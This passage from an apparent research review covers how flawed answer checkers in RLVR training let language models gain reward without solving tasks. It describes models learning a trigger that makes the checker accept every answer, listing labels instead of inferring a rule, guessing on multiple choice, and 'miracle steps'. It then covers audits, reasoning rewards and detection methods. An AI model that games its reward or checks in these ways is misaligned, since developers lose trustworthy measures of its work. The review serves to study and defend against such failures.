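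These results limit what the index J can predict. J is close to 1 at the start of a run if few responses contain the trigger. The analysis based on J then predicts steady progress, because it assumes that the error rates stay fixed. But once every response contains the trigger, the checker accepts all wrong answers and J falls to zero.

### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also cut the near-miss range in half by accepting errors in only one direction. If the right answer is 200 and the tolerance is 10%, the original checker accepts 180 to 220, and the one-sided version accepts only 200 to 220. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse results, especially for OLMo.

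A likely explanation is that the two ranges reward different targets. If a policy makes small random slips, the symmetric rule is most likely to accept its answers when it aims for 200, the right answer. The one-sided rule is most likely to accept them when it aims for about 210, so training pushes the policy towards overestimates. A team that chose the checker with the lower initial error rate would pick the more harmful one.

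### Tolerances in exam checkers

The near-miss ranges of 10% and 100% are much wider than the 1% allowed by Aryabhata 2 and *Physics-R1* or the 5% allowed by the physics-simulator project. But training can fail even with a narrow range. Egashira and colleagues tested tolerances as small as 0.01% on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Training reached a plateau at 0.01% and collapsed at every wider tolerance they tried. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding near misses taught it little. Aryabhata 2 also started from a capable, already trained model.

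Decimal sums are unusually prone to near misses. If the answer is 1,043.9201, a tolerance of 0.01% allows errors of up to about 0.1. In an exam question, by contrast, a wrong formula or a missing factor of two usually changes the answer by far more than 1%, and many answers are option letters, which must match exactly. Training with a 1% tolerance most plausibly teaches a model to round early, which matters mainly when the answer must be exact.

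The fixed minimum tolerance in Aryabhata 2's numeric rule is more worrying in principle. It accepts 0 for every reference answer of 0.01 or less, so the same wrong response can be marked correct on many questions, much as "Certainly" was. Training would reinforce this only if the policy answered 0 often enough and the question bank contained enough of these small values.

Aryabhata 2's exam scores would not reveal the problem, because the evaluation also marked a numerical answer correct whenever the rules accepted it. Nobody has published a comparison between training on exam questions with a tolerance of 1% to 5% and training on them with an oracle reward, so the size of the effect is unknown.

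### Wrong programs that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a much milder effect in a study of programming tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the threshold for success before seeing the results. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public dataset. In one version, a program earned the reward by passing the dataset's own tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

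The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On 292 held-out tasks scored with the larger test sets, the models trained on the weaker tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered limit of 1.5.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger test sets had rejected and found that only 47.57% were really wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty test or an input that the task did not allow. Counting every disagreement as a wrong reward would therefore have roughly doubled the number of wrong rewards reported.

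Any harm would also have been hard to detect in this study, because the models gained only about two points on the held-out tasks with either set of tests. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, the faultless checker raised single-attempt accuracy by 65 points or more.

Still, the wrong rewards did not grow as they had in the arithmetic runs. Programs that passed only the weaker tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Preregistered runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth, but this result is convincing for only one of them because the test for growth was not sensitive enough for the other.

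The policy probably had nothing general to learn from these errors. Each weak set of tests accepts particular wrong programs for one task, and a mistake that passes there usually fails elsewhere. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were different. The untrained models had already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the rewards went to existing behavior and not to a new way of passing the tests.

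### Errors that work on many questions

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea with a model of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer, so the checker's error rate stayed constant.

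Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each question had its own wrong answer that the checker accepted, training reduced this to 2.5%, and accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one such answer, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training and accuracy was 84.0%, though results varied widely between runs. With a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs.

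The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every question. If the checker wrongly accepts 37 on only one question, training still penalizes 37 on the others whenever the model produces it, which makes 37 less likely on the first question too. This correction is absent when the checker accepts 37 on every question. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each question its own copy of the parameters. They hypothesize that it explains why studies of larger models disagree.

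In exam training, checker errors that look alike in an audit can differ in whether they reward the same wrong response across many questions. A wrong key for one question rewards an answer that would be marked wrong on most other questions. The 1% tolerance accepts a different set of wrong numbers for each counting problem. But a checker that accepted "ABCD" on every multiple-correct question would reward the same response each time.

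Rule-based checkers can reward responses that don't solve the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which the model must work out a rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the response gives the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The training reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250.

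### Right answers from bad reasoning

An exam checker also rewards responses that reach the right answer by luck or faulty logic. JEE and NEET give marks for such responses too, but a tutoring company also wants a sound explanation.

A policy can guess on any multiple-choice question. Suppose its reasoning on a hard question usually leads to the same tempting wrong option and is right only 10% of the time. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so training would favour guessing. The last phase of Aryabhata 2's training used questions that a larger model had failed four times in a row, so guessing may succeed more often than reasoning on some of them.

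Right answers often come with faulty reasoning, even when problems have no answer options. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a 32-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning of three models on mathematics problems. It found flaws such as guesses and unjustified jumps in 20% to 40% of the responses with right answers. As the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's accuracy rose, but the flawed share stayed near 30%. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 18.2% of the steps in responses with right answers were wrong. In responses with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right. A single reward for the whole response therefore reinforces many wrong steps and discourages many right ones.

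Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people examine responses that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, from a model trained only on final answers. One type of error is like reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Another is assuming without justification that a triangle is equilateral, in a problem where the equilateral case happens to give the right answer. A third, which the team calls a miracle step, is when the right answer suddenly appears after working that does not lead to it.

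Some miracle steps may come from memory. When the team made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers, the right one was among them for 83% of the problems where its solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those where its solutions had other flaws. This suggests the model could often find the answer without its written reasoning, though the result doesn't prove that the model had memorized the problems.

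### Grading the reasoning

Ding and colleagues changed the reward so that a right answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if its reasoning is flawed, while a wrong answer earns −1. The effect of the 0 reward changes as the policy improves. If a group of eight responses has one sound, one flawed and six wrong, the average reward is −0.625, so training encourages the flawed response. If the group has five sound, one flawed and two wrong, the average is +0.375, so training discourages the flawed response.

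The policy can therefore learn from lucky or careless solutions at first and move away from them later. Models trained this way scored higher on two mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond than models trained with the ordinary reward, and a smaller share of their responses had flawed reasoning. Training time increased by less than 20% because the judge was a model with only 4 billion parameters.

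Mang and colleagues used marking schemes instead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one for each problem, and a small model used it to score the whole solution from 0 to 10. They compared this reward with a plain correct-or-not reward on the same 4-billion-parameter model. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Across their tests, the number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions showed more work. Gemini also supplied the scores for training the small scoring model and judged the final solutions, but a human check found no sign that it favoured the new model.

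The gap between answers and reasoning also appears in models that read images. According to *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), ordinary training on final answers raised accuracy, but not the share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning that supported it. That share was 47.4% after ordinary training and 54.7% when the reward also ranked the right responses in a group by their reasoning. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), a judge model scored the reasoning in responses with right answers during training. The reasoning improved on the problems the policy was learning but stayed poor on many it failed to learn, which suggests that shortcuts had produced the right answers.

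Rewarding reasoning can create new flaws for a policy to exploit. Ding and colleagues also tried a reward based on the share of steps that came before the first error. The policy learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the difficult ones, and its progress stalled. The physics-simulator project guarded against this kind of risk by filtering out questions that a known shortcut could solve, but a filter removes only the shortcuts its designer thought of.

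### Using a faultless checker some of the time

Egashira and colleagues tested whether replacing the flawed checker with a faultless one at regular intervals could rescue a run. In runs that would otherwise have reached a plateau, using the faultless checker once every 10 steps was enough to make improvement merely delayed. With the "python" trigger, using it once every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, but using it every second step prevented it.

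The policy usually kept the trigger even when the method worked. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the flawed checker accepted everything and the steps that used it had no effect. The policy then learned only from the steps with the faultless checker. These were one step in ten, or 50 in a run of 500, which explains why progress was slow.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) spread the extra checks across individual responses. In their test, a small Qwen model had to replace a series of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right.

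The researchers then audited accepted answers and lowered the probability of those that were wrong. They adjusted each update so that it would not slow the growth in the overall acceptance rate. This adjustment moves probability from wrong accepted answers to right ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. This was an easy case because there was one obvious way to cheat, which the model had learned from examples before the reinforcement learning began.

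At the scale of Aryabhata 2, audits of this kind would need a judge model. If the Aryabhata 2 checker accepted half of the estimated 1.5 million rollouts, a quarter of the accepted answers would be almost 190,000, too many for people to check. The judge model's own mistakes would then affect the audit.

### How to notice the problem

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal wrongly accepted answers. Suppose the checker accepts 900 responses and would accept the same ones whether all were right or 300 were wrong. Every reward, update and probability in the record would be identical in both cases, so more logging would not help. The proof assumes that the checker is the only source of information about correctness, which is not true if a person sees that the responses have become empty.

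The most direct warning sign is a difference between the training reward and the oracle reward on the policy's current responses. Huang and colleagues used this comparison to discover that their judge was being gamed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls a version of this difference the reward-correctness gap and uses a stricter checker in place of the oracle. It also proposes searching, before training begins, for wrong answers that a checker accepts.

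For exam questions, a team could run the ordinary checker and one with tighter tolerances on the same rollouts, then inspect the answers that only the ordinary checker accepts. If the share of these answers rises, the team would have reason to pause and investigate, even if most turn out to differ only by harmless rounding.

Zhang's study shows that a check before training can find some errors with little compute. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and recorded how many passed the weaker tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would produce wrong rewards in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the wrong rewards. But an early check can miss responses that the policy produces only later in training.

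Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also advise reporting the oracle reward alongside the training reward. They recommend reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one, since reporting only the best one can hide a later collapse.

A review of 58 studies concludes that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Controlled experiments support this well, but the evidence covers few kinds of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematics, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Only seven studies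 tested a defence against exploitable wrong rewards during training, each on one task or a few models.
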